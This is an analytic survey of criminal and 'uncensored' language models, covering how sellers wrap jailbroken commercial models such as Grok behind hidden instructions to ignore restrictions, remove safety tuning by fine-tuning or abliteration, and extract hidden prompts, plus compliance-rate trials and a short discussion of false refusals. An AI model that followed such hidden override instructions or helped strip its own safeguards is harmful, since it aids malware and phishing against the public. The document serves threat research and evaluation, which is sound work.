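# Safety behaviour of language models built or altered for criminal use

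## What are criminal and uncensored language models, and what counts as safe behaviour?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models they offer to the public to decline requests for help with crimes. Two kinds of product are presented as lacking this restraint. On underground forums, sellers advertise chatbots for writing malicious code and phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). On public hosting sites, hobbyists and small companies share "uncensored" models that anyone can download for free. Some of the criminal chatbots run on these free models.

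### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a model only to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The result, called a base model, may respond to a question with an answer, or with more questions if its training text makes a list of questions likely. Some developers already leave harmful material out of the training text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, judge that this may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

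Developers then tune the model for safety. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train the models to withstand them. This training changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces, so any copy of the model has the same tendency to refuse.

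A provider that runs a model on its own servers can add protection outside the weights. It can filter what users send and what the model returns, watch accounts for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 mainstream models, the ordinary products against which people measure uncensored ones. Filters blocked about 2% of the requests, and the models themselves declined 77% and complied with 21%, mostly in full. The compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in part or in full, ranged from 8% to 38% across the models.

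Base models, which have had no safety tuning, still refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, against 90% for the chat versions of the same models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 15.6%, 35.2% and 48.0% for three other base models. One possible cause is contamination, since the web now contains many chatbot transcripts, refusals included, and a base model imitates its training text. But contamination can't fully explain the refusals, because one of the models in the 2024 test was trained almost entirely on text older than ChatGPT and still refused about half the time.

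However, these rates depend heavily on the prompt. In the discussion under the 2024 post, an older base model refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question format and 100% when the prompt began with a description of a polite, helpful assistant. A base model continues a document, and assistants in documents sometimes refuse requests. Kissane and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the exact figures.

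### Four products under one label

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In the stricter sense, an uncensored model is an open-weight model with little or no safety tuning, either because it never had any or because someone removed it. Sellers use the word more loosely, and a buyer may get any of four things.

A criminal language model may be a wrapper service, which passes its customers' requests to someone else's model (the backend), usually with hidden instructions added. When the backend is a safety-tuned commercial model, those instructions contain a jailbreak, which is wording that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse, without changing its weights. All the provider's safeguards, including its safety tuning and filters, stay in place, and the provider can still see the traffic and close the account. The customer is paying for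 a workaround that depends on a weakness the provider may repair.

It may also be an open-weight model with its safety tuning removed. People do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, or by refusal removal, a direct edit of the weights that the literature calls abliteration. 10a Labs notes in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that these techniques act on the refusals trained into the weights, not on outside filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. They add that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model or recall the copies already in circulation. The altered model may still show residual refusal, meaning refusals that the modification failed to remove. It may also have gaps in its knowledge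 if the original model's developer filtered the training text.

A base model that never had safety tuning can also be called uncensored. It has no filters or monitoring, and its only refusals are imitated. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of uncensored models and their criminal uses, counts one widely downloaded base model as uncensored because it has no moderation mechanism. The same model refused 15.6% of harmful queries in the tests by Yu and colleagues, so the label fits its history better than its behaviour.

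The last possibility is that there is no model at all. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes paying for three advertised services, including WormGPT, and never receiving access. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, negotiated at length with the seller of another criminal chatbot and got a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of the login page. Talos concluded that no working product existed, and other victims reported the same experience. Non-delivery is weaker evidence of fraud when the buyer is a researcher, because some sellers turn away customers they suspect of working against them. One vendor in the 2024 study broke off the sale after questions about what the product could do. If there is no model, there are no safeguards to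 assess, and the fraud harms the buyer.

Criminal and uncensored language models are recent. *Malla* covers 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between the end of November 2022 and October 2023, and identifies 14 criminal services. Of those with a known release date, the first two appeared in April 2023 and most of the others in July and August. Uncensored versions of open-weight models, many of them hobby projects, were circulating by then, and at least one of the services directed its users to such a model.

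### What a model can do with a harmful request

Real examples would be dangerous or unpleasant to print, so suppose that a model has been safety-tuned to refuse requests for pancake recipes, and that a user asks for one.

| Response | Schematic example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with making pancakes." |
| Hedge | "Pancakes generally involve a batter and some heat. Methods vary." |
| Answer with a warning | "Hot pans cause burns and I advise against this. Mix flour, eggs and milk, then fry the batter in butter." |
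| Full answer | "Mix 100 g of flour, two eggs and 300 ml of milk. Fry in butter for a minute on each side." |
| Useless or garbled answer | "Pancakes are the pan of cakes of the pan", or a confident recipe that calls for sand |

A hedge is a vague, partial or qualified answer that falls short of both refusal and full compliance. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from the middle rows of the table, which researchers classify differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance, because the user still gets the content, and counts a deflection without substance as refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies an answer that comes with a disclaimer as "partial refusal". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses "partial compliance" for replies that look cooperative but are deliberately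 vague or incomplete.

This choice can greatly change the reported compliance rate. If a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 40 refusals, 20 hedges, 20 answers with a warning and 20 full answers, the first set of rules gives a compliance rate of 40%. For the same model, a researcher who counted only the full answers would report 20%, and one who counted both kinds of answer, plus hedges as partial compliance, would report 60%. Compliance rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing how each study classified hedges and answers with warnings.

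Li and colleagues add the rule that a response should be graded on the content it provides, regardless of whether it says it will refuse or comply. Responses sometimes state a refusal and then answer the request anyway, or agree to help and then give no answer.

Garbled answers cause a different problem. Kissane and colleagues scored refusals by looking for a stock opening phrase such as "I'm sorry", then checked replies by hand. The phrase search alone can't separate nonsense from compliance, since neither opens with an apology. Nonsense gives a criminal no uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's ability to do harm beyond what other sources give. But it is poor evidence of safety because it reflects a lack of ability, and a more capable model with the same training might well have answered properly.

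The older view was that a safe model should refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. OpenAI trained its models roughly that way until *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) set out a replacement. The paper argues that refusal training makes a model's response depend on how a request sounds. When asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material, an earlier OpenAI model answered a neutrally worded request in full and refused one that sounded more suspicious.

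The replacement gives the model three options: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that points to something safer. During training the reward for each reply is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have $s = 1$ and $h = 0.2$, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe general overview with $h = 0.7$ earns 0.7. The model thus learns to prefer the overview. In OpenAI's own controlled comparison, models trained this way were safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

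This makes a vague answer to a risky question harder to interpret. In a model with this kind of training, the vagueness may be what the developer wanted. In an uncensored model, it could be left over from safety tuning, or the model may not know the details. The transcript alone often won't show which.

### "Uncensored" as a claim to be tested

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests and found an average compliance rate of 80.0%, against 19.2% for unmodified models. The modifications work, but the modified models still did not comply with about one unsafe request in five. Makers of such models often promise that they never refuse, and a 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public repeats that promise in its headline, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

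Sellers of criminal chatbots have an interest in overstating how uncensored their models are, and buyers have nowhere to complain. Even researchers often have to take the "uncensored" label partly on trust. In their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues identified uncensored models largely from their descriptions and their relations to other models, because installing and testing hundreds of thousands of models was impractical. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. This supports the method, but showing that a model can produce harmful content doesn't show that it never refuses.

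### Reasons to want fewer refusals

Safety tuning also causes false refusals, which have become a research problem in their own right. The chat models tested by Kissane and colleagues refused 3% of harmless requests. False refusals are a particular problem for people who defend computer networks, because they have to ask how attacks work, and their questions look much like an attacker's. An AI security executive told Michigan Public that models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors, and an academic researcher suggested that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Safety researchers also have to get past a model's refusals to find out whether it has enough knowledge to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes models trained to comply with everything as important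 for that purpose. Some people object on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss.

It is hard to say how much of the demand is of this kind. 10a Labs examined 1,643 published applications built to use uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as capable of serving legitimate or harmful ends. The split is rough because an AI model did the sorting and no human checked a sample. The larger category also doesn't separate mostly legitimate applications from mostly harmful ones.

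Fiction is probably the easiest case to sympathise with. A novelist wants villains who threaten people and scenes that turn violent, and a model that interrupts with moral warnings is less useful for writing them. 10a Labs counted only 92 role-play and storytelling applications among the 1,643, and those categories were for sexual content. Under the grading rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a story that contains the working details of a crime still counts as compliance, though a thriller can usually do without them.

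## What runs behind the chatbots sold to criminals?

Most sellers of criminal chatbots rent or download someone else's language model and put their own name on it, and few build one themselves. How the chatbot treats a harmful request therefore depends first on the underlying model. Customers seldom know which model that is, because sellers tend to advertise their products as original work.

### How investigators identify a backend

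The most direct way to identify the model behind a service is to read the service's program code. Some sellers provide the source code, and Lin and colleagues could see in two such products which OpenAI model the program contacted. Part of a website's code also runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. In other cases, the data sent between the browser and the service includes the model's name. Models behind chatbots on public hosting platforms are even easier to identify, since the platform may show the model on the chatbot's page.

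When the code and traffic don't establish which model a service uses, investigators can compare the service's responses with those of known models. Lin and colleagues did this for three services. They sent malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 responses, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of its attributions were right and that it recognised about 87% of each model's responses. The classifier can only choose among the six candidates, so it would misidentify a service running on any other model. For these three services, its answers agreed with the sellers' statements or with the traffic.

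Investigators can also ask the chatbot what it is, but its answer is the weakest evidence because a language model can't inspect its own weights. The answer comes from its training text and the seller's hidden instructions. Those instructions are more informative, and investigators can often extract them from the chatbot. Lin and colleagues recovered the instructions of 54 out of 55 chatbots that concealed them. The same method worked 93% of the time on 143 chatbots whose instructions were public.

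### The first systematic picture: 212 services in 2023

These methods come from *Malla*, the 2024 paper that first studied criminal chatbots systematically. Of the 212 services it covers, 14 were commercial products from underground markets and 198 were free chatbots that anyone could use on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. The researchers found the free ones by searching the platforms for terms from sellers' listings. This turned up 749 chatbots, of which 571 had suspicious descriptions. The researchers sent malicious requests to each of those 571 and counted a chatbot if at least one of three attempts produced usable malicious content.

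The researchers found eight backends. Four were OpenAI models, two were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two were open-weight models that third parties had fine-tuned. Almost all the free chatbots ran on safety-tuned commercial models with a jailbreak. Of the free chatbots, 180 used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 16 used Claude, and two used an open-weight model. This partly reflects what the platforms offered to people building chatbots.

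The commercial services were more varied. Lin and colleagues obtained working samples of nine and identified the backend of seven. Three used GPT-3.5, one used a fine-tuned open-weight model, and three used Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. At least two of those three sent customers' requests to OpenAI without any jailbreak. The Davinci models were commercial products available only through OpenAI's servers, so a commercial backend does not guarantee refusals, and the seller's choice of model matters.

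To test the output, Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements: 21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They sent each request to each service three times, so a service's score for code rests on 63 responses and its score for emails on only 15. A response first had to contain the kind of thing requested. Code then had to compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program and run it. Websites had to display in a browser, and emails had to score as easy to read on a standard formula. The researchers ran whatever passed these checks through commercial detectors of malware, spam and phishing.

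Grouping the results for malicious code by backend gives these ranges:

| Backend | Services | Responses that contained code | Responses with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 14–78% | 5–67% |
| Davinci-002 or Davinci-003 | 3 | 89–100% | 52–65% |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | 1 | 90% | 21% |
| Jailbreak prompts, backend unnamed | 2 | 24–52% | 11–29% |

The share of responses containing code roughly measures compliance, although it excludes answers that explained an attack in prose. The Davinci models and the open-weight model nearly always produced code, while the GPT-3.5 services often didn't. This difference is consistent with safety tuning still working in the GPT-3.5 services despite their criminal branding.

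But the three GPT-3.5 services differ too much for the backend to explain everything. Lin and colleagues list one as running a "censored" model and mention no jailbreak. It cost $120 a month and, by their account, failed at all three kinds of task. The service that produced code most often apparently had a jailbreak that worked. The paper's overview lists an uncensored model for this service, but the traffic and the classifier both indicate GPT-3.5.

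The open-weight service rarely failed to write code, but less than a quarter of that code compiled, and none of its phishing websites displayed properly.

The free chatbots often refused requests. When asked for phishing websites, they declined on ethical grounds in 55% of responses on Poe and 48% on FlowGPT. The rate among all 571 suspicious chatbots was probably higher, because the researchers included only those that had already produced malicious content at least once. They also took the requests from advertisements, where sellers presumably show what their products do well.

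Lin and colleagues also tested whether the output worked in practice. They ran 22 compilable programs generated by the services to attack two known vulnerabilities, and none succeeded. Over a third only printed a description of the vulnerability, and the same number downloaded a web page about it. Seven of 39 attempts worked against a training platform with deliberately weak programs. The code was usually malicious in purpose, though. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that compiled and escaped detection, and judged only four to be harmless.

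The phishing material was also less convincing than what criminals were already using. In a survey with 83 valid participants, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, against 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The survey hid senders' addresses and web addresses, so it compared only the content.

All of this describes 2023. The backends are now several generations old, so the scores for code quality are a poor guide to what a seller could offer in 2026. Getting around a model's refusals is still different from using a model that rarely refuses.

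### WormGPT, one name for several models

The best-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, is missing from these tests because Lin and colleagues never received access to it. Simonovich (2025) reports in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that WormGPT was announced on a hacking forum in March 2023 and released in June. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

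According to most accounts, WormGPT was built on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J is a base model, so WormGPT would have had no trained refusals to bypass. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of accounts suggests. Cybersixgill, a threat intelligence company, reports that the seller named GPT-J-6B when asked on a Russian-language forum in July 2023. WormGPT's creator said the same in an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, but declined to discuss where the models came from. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes only that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on it. None of these accounts is based on the program's code or an analysis of its output.

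The claim that WormGPT had special training in malware also comes from its creator. But he told Krebs on Security that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. He said its advantage was a large dataset.

If WormGPT's backend was GPT-J, most of the refusals that customers met must have come from the seller. By August 2023 the creator said he had blocked requests about murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He was also working on blocking emails that trick companies into paying false invoices, and said the chatbot already mostly left these incomplete. He wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored, not criminal. Weeks earlier, the seller's forum account was still promising malware that antivirus programs would miss. A seller can therefore add restrictions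 to a model that has none, but customers must rely on the seller's description of them.

WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs on Security published the interview and the creator's name. Its makers blamed the media attention. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT's addresses between 20 July and 12 September, so money was still arriving five weeks after the closure.

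Other sellers then took over the name. Rapid7, another security company, considers WormGPT the leading example of how long a criminal brand can outlast its product. Simonovich gained access to two later chatbots called WormGPT, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. Both worked through the messaging app Telegram, and neither seemed related to GPT-J.

The 2025 chatbot disclosed that it ran on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its hidden instructions gave it a criminal character and told it to bypass Grok's restrictions. The 2024 chatbot's hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot described technical details of its own design that matched Mixtral's. Simonovich has "high confidence" that it ran on Mixtral. The mention in the instructions is better evidence than the design details, because the seller had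 a practical reason to put it there, whereas the details are public and a model could have learned them from its training text. Simonovich also thinks the seller probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material, though the instructions can't confirm this.

Unit 42 has since examined another product, WormGPT 4, whose makers will not say which model it runs on. Someone who bought "WormGPT" in 2023 and again in 2025 may have received a base model the first time and a jailbroken commercial model the second, with quite different refusals. Testing one product sold under this name therefore does not show how another will behave.

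### Kriminal.ai and its suppliers

In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown analysed a newer service, Kriminal.ai. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a chatbot with subscriptions of up to $99 a month, sold on an ordinary website that Google indexes. Its sellers had told a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown concluded that it was. An API is the connection through which one program uses another company's model.

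The main evidence is a list of suppliers in the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. Each entry links to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit with that supplier. The list gives Grok as the main engine for all conversations. Open-weight models from Meta and Mistral handle specialist tasks through an intermediary that offers many companies' models. The list is better evidence than anything in the advertising because the operators made it for their own bookkeeping and had little reason to put false names in it.

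ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it ran on, and it answered Grok 4. The chatbot also disclosed its hidden instructions, a single block of text added to every request that tells the model to ignore its restrictions. ThreatDown calls such answers only suggestive, because operators can make a chatbot report whatever they like.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes the finding about Grok as the strongest in the investigation because two separate methods support it. That seems right about the supplier, but the versions don't match. The supplier list mentions only versions of Grok 3, so either the list was out of date or the chatbot misidentified its version. Two versions of a model can have different safety tuning, so a researcher who wanted to explain Kriminal's refusals would need to know which one it used.

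The evidence that Kriminal uses Claude is weaker. The site's code offers Claude for long documents, but ThreatDown could not establish how Kriminal had obtained access, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that it was using Claude.

If the code is accurate, a single subscription covers several models from different developers. The same request might then get a refusal in one mode and an answer in another. An overall compliance rate for Kriminal would average over several models and depend on which modes the tester used.

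Like Kriminal, which presents rented models as its own, the criminal model Xanthorox is supposedly independent, but Google reports that it relies on jailbroken commercial models.

### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

In December 2026 several Russian news outlets reported that sellers were passing off ordinary language models as AI for hackers. The finding comes from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that worked with ITMO University in St Petersburg on the study *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* ("On the darknet, ordinary language models are sold as 'hacker AI'", 2026) gives a detailed account.

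Positive Technologies studied the leaked source code of one service and found that it ran on an open-weight Mistral model. The model assembled its answers from publicly available cybersecurity articles, and its hidden instructions were to act as an AI without restrictions. The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

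Leaked source code is about the best evidence of a backend there is, but this leak covers only one service. The reports also say that sellers on underground markets charge $60 to $700 for general-purpose models under such labels, a claim about the wider market that the leak alone can't establish.

The headline of CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), a report based on information from Positive Technologies, describes the buyers as beginners. This is plausible, since an experienced attacker would soon notice that the tool was retelling public articles, but the leak as described gives the number of people who paid without indicating their skill.

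Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) cites experts as saying that customers overpay for "ordinary safe models". The evidence supports "ordinary" better than "safe". The code shows that customers paid for an unmodified model they could have downloaded for free, but it doesn't show how often that model refuses requests, particularly when hidden instructions tell it to act as though it had no restrictions.

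### Rented and downloaded models

Security companies disagree about how common each arrangement is. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around sellers who jailbreak commercial models, despite recurring claims of independent ones. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, analysed over 7,400 underground posts about AI. Its *Dark AI* (2026) instead estimates that about 30% of the "uncensored" models on offer are public models with preset instructions, and that the other 70% are open-weight models fine-tuned to produce malicious content.

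BI.ZONE and Trend Micro may be describing different things, since BI.ZONE includes models that people share for free and Trend Micro is mainly concerned with services. BI.ZONE also doesn't explain how it determined what each product ran on, which matters because sellers routinely misdescribe their products. ThreatDown reports both developments, with the most active paid tools running on rented commercial models while other criminal use moves to models that run offline.

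The distinction matters because a rented model can change without the seller's agreement. OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, and the three services in the *Malla* study that depended on them stopped working. The service with the open-weight backend was still accessible that March. One surviving service is weak evidence, and two others had disappeared because their websites closed, which was unrelated to the retirements.

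Providers may also fix the weakness that a jailbreak exploits, and forum activity suggests that criminals have to keep finding new jailbreaks. More than 77% of the posts that BI.ZONE analysed were about getting round the restrictions of public models. Discussion rose sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Sellers change their services too. Simonovich extracted one set of hidden instructions from the Grok-based WormGPT and a different set a few days later. A compliance rate measured for a wrapper service may therefore no longer be accurate a month after the test.

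A downloaded model does not change, so anyone who tests the same file with the same instructions and settings should get much the same results years later.

The service that Positive Technologies examined falls between the two. Its seller used an open-weight model from Mistral, and the published accounts don't suggest that anyone had altered the weights. Any safety tuning was presumably still there, and the seller relied on hidden instructions to get round it, as a wrapper does. Customers didn't run the model themselves, so the seller could have replaced it or changed its instructions at any time without telling them. A customer has to run a model on their own computer to be sure that its behaviour won't change.

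## What happened when researchers put requests to these services?

A service's backend gives only a rough idea of how it treats harmful requests, because the seller's hidden instructions and rules also affect the answers. Researchers can test this directly by sending the service harmful requests, as Lin and colleagues did with nine commercial services in 2023. Most later trials come from security companies and are much smaller, and one used only a single request. Other reports read like trials but describe only what a seller advertised.

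### Trials with a handful of requests

Xanthorox had one of the more varied trials. Its seller announced it in October 2024 and charges $300 a month for the web version. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo describe testing it for Trend Micro. They asked for malicious code and information useful to criminals, and briefly tried role-playing with it.

Sancho and colleagues describe two coding requests in detail, one for a program that runs concealed code and one for a tool that disguises scripts. Xanthorox answered both. They judged the code well commented and effective but don't explain how they checked it, and they mention no refusal or warning.

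Requests for information were less successful. Xanthorox had no internet access and did not know about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords to provide, but it offered to write code for sorting through stolen data. These failures reflect missing abilities and are not evidence of safety tuning.

The researchers did not ask for phishing websites, because the seller threatens to close the account of anyone who makes them. They write that Xanthorox can produce such sites anyway, but do not give their evidence. The seller's terms also forbid content that could unlawfully harm a company, which is odd because the seller also sells a version meant to turn requests for malware into finished programs. The researchers saw that version only in a demonstration video.

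Google confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox was using its models, which may explain some of these limits. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the seller leaves out features such as web access because Google might notice the traffic. If they are right, the seller's fear of losing a supplier is part of what restrains Xanthorox's customers. The researchers called the product "somewhat underwhelming".

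An earlier article, published by SiliconANGLE (2025) in April 2025, reported that Xanthorox could work offline and collect material from the web by itself. But in Trend Micro's trial, the internet access setting only produced an error message, and the chatbot depended on Google's servers, so it couldn't work offline. The seller may have changed the product in the meantime, but the earlier description also matches the seller's claim that Xanthorox was self-contained.

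In late 2025 Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, which costs $50 a month, and KawaiiGPT, which is free. The researchers asked WormGPT 4 for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and a ransom note. They asked KawaiiGPT for a phishing email, a ransom note, code for spreading from one computer to another, and code for stealing emails. Unit 42's article shows an answer to each of the six requests.

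Unit 42's article does not mention refusals, but some may have occurred. It doesn't give the total number of requests, and a writer choosing screenshots to illustrate a dangerous tool would naturally choose ones where the tool answered. The screenshots show no reluctance. WormGPT 4 introduced its ransomware as "silent, fast, and brutal", and KawaiiGPT often begins with a cute greeting. A seller can produce this tone with a few lines of hidden instructions, so it is weak evidence of how the underlying model was trained.

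Unit 42 calls the code functional, but describes some of it in captions as "rudimentary" or "basic", and does not report running any of it. It also says that KawaiiGPT's code for spreading through a network was not especially novel. Yet it concludes with a warning that "sophisticated, unrestricted AI" is now a readily available product. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds little evidence that KawaiiGPT offers more than basic generative AI. Unit 42's screenshots seem to support Rapid7's view more than Unit 42's own conclusion.

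The trial of Luciferus was even smaller, with only one request. Sophos, another security company, found the service advertised on a hacking forum in August 2026 as a system that answers "without moral or ethical restrictions". According to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026), Sophos asked for a simple program that controls someone else's computer remotely. The cheapest version of the service explained in Russian how such malware works and then supplied source code. Markovic mentions no refusal or warning. Sophos did not run the code, so its usefulness is unknown.

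Sophos concluded that the answer supports the seller's claim that Luciferus responds to direct requests for malware, but that answer was to one simple request. Sophos could not confirm the seller's claim to use its own model with 120 billion parameters. It thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One answer isn't enough to tell whether someone removed the model's safety tuning or got past it with hidden instructions alone.

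It is possible to calculate how little a few answers establish. If a service complies with a share $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that it complies with $n$ requests in a row is $p^n$. By the usual statistical convention, a researcher can rule out values of $p$ that make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

$$p \ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a service answers the only request it is given, its true compliance rate could still be as low as 5%. Four answers out of four raise that minimum to 47%, and 100 out of 100 raise it to 97%. These figures assume that the requests are a random sample of what criminals might ask and that the researchers reported every attempt. The mainstream models tested by Li and colleagues complied with 21% of harmful requests, so an ordinary chatbot could quite easily answer a single test request.

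Judgements of usefulness are also unreliable when they rest on one or two examples. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext asked the original WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a false invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". After Krebs on Security reproduced the email, one reader commented that it had "pretty much all the red flags" of phishing. Neither SlashNext nor the reader tested the email on potential recipients.

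Help Net Security's *DIG AI* gives a similar judgement of a darknet chatbot that the security company Resecurity examined. It describes the chatbot's output as sufficient for malicious activity in practice. The seller says the chatbot runs on a version of ChatGPT, and if so, the result might not last.

### Advertisements that read like trials

Trellix, a security company, brought MessiahGPT to wider attention in August 2026 with *Weaponized AI* (2026), a report on AI products in underground markets. The seller claims to have trained the model from scratch with no safety tuning and, in Trellix's words, "no concept of harm or illegality". The advertisement lists malware, phishing, fraud, physical attacks and dangerous chemicals among the model's uses. A table in the advertisement presents MessiahGPT as the only model that answers in every category, while three mainstream models refuse.

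All of this comes from the seller. Trellix reproduces the seller's examples but reports no requests of its own, so it provides no independent evidence about refusals, hedges, warnings or the quality of the answers. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) repeats the same claims and notes that the researchers could not verify them.

Trellix considers the technical claims impossible to verify from outside. That is fair for the claims about training, since outsiders cannot inspect a model that stays on the seller's servers. But they can test whether a chatbot refuses a request by making the request, and MessiahGPT offered free queries without registration. There may have been good legal or ethical reasons not to use them, but whether MessiahGPT refuses requests remains untested.

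The published work on Kriminal.ai has a similar gap. ThreatDown studied the service's code and asked the chatbot about its model and instructions, but does not report sending it harmful requests. Kriminal.ai advertises "99% questions answered" on its homepage but doesn't define "answered", so the figure could include refusals. SecureWorld warns that the site's figures for messages and users also come from the seller.

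### The nearest thing to a common test

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout gave the same four tasks to criminal chatbots, open-weight models and ordinary commercial models. Two tasks were to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and two were to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The researchers allowed repeated attempts and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers and technical failures. This makes the study much more informative about safety behaviour than the smaller trials, although it was mainly meant to measure ability.

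Forescout collected 23 criminal or hacking-themed services and managed to test 11. One of the 11 refused the first exploit task. Forescout found this surprising for an "underground" model and thought the refusal probably came from a commercial backend. Another service completed the first task but refused the second, harder one in one of its attempts.

Forescout reported that two of 17 commercial models and one of 16 open-weight models also refused the first exploit task. With groups this small, the difference between one in 11 and two in 17 is not meaningful. These figures also understate how reluctant some of the commercial models were. One refused three times before complying, and two others wrote an exploit only after the researchers kept asking.

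These results are hard to reconcile with Trend Micro's statement that commercial chatbots reject any attempt to generate malicious code. Sancho and colleagues do not report sending their own requests to an ordinary chatbot, so it isn't clear how many of Xanthorox's answers a customer could have got elsewhere without paying $300.

Forescout's researchers presented themselves as security professionals who were reviewing code or testing a system they controlled, so their requests were not openly criminal. A safety-tuned model may reasonably help such a person, so the low number of refusals doesn't show how the same models would respond to someone who admitted to planning a crime.

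One chatbot in the study, a WormGPT that ran on Grok, gave teaching examples when asked for an exploit. Forescout classed this as a "non-compliant" failure, a category that also includes generic advice. The response resembles a hedge, and it might have come from Grok's safety tuning, a lack of ability, or a misunderstanding of the request.

Many other failures were technical. Several chatbots worked through Telegram, which limits the length of messages, and some treated every message as a new conversation. One web platform removed special characters that the code needed. A tester who recorded only whether a useful answer came back could not have told these failures from refusals.

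Six of the 11 services eventually produced a working exploit for the easier task. None completed the harder task, but three commercial models did. Forescout concluded that attackers gained little from criminal services in this kind of technical work. Models have improved since then. In Forescout's 2026 follow-up, half of the commercial and open-weight models tested wrote a working exploit for the easier task without human guidance.

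The follow-up left out criminal chatbots because the researchers found no convincing new ones to test. It did find that a newer OpenAI model refused both exploit tasks, which an earlier one had completed with a researcher's help. The two tests used different formats, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, ordinary models can become stricter from one generation to the next, so a criminal chatbot that seemed no more compliant than mainstream models in 2025 might seem more compliant than those of 2026.

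### What buyers complain about

In security companies' accounts of underground forums, the complaints are about fraud, abandoned products and poor results. None of these accounts describes a buyer complaining about a refusal, though someone who pays for an AI without limits would have good reason to.

This is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because the companies choose which posts to report, and a buyer who got a refusal might write only that the product doesn't work. Trellix also found an advertisement that indirectly suggests buyers do meet unwanted restrictions. In it, a reseller of access to commercial models said it had no filters of its own. Trellix reads this as a response to a known problem, that some resellers add filters on top of the provider's.

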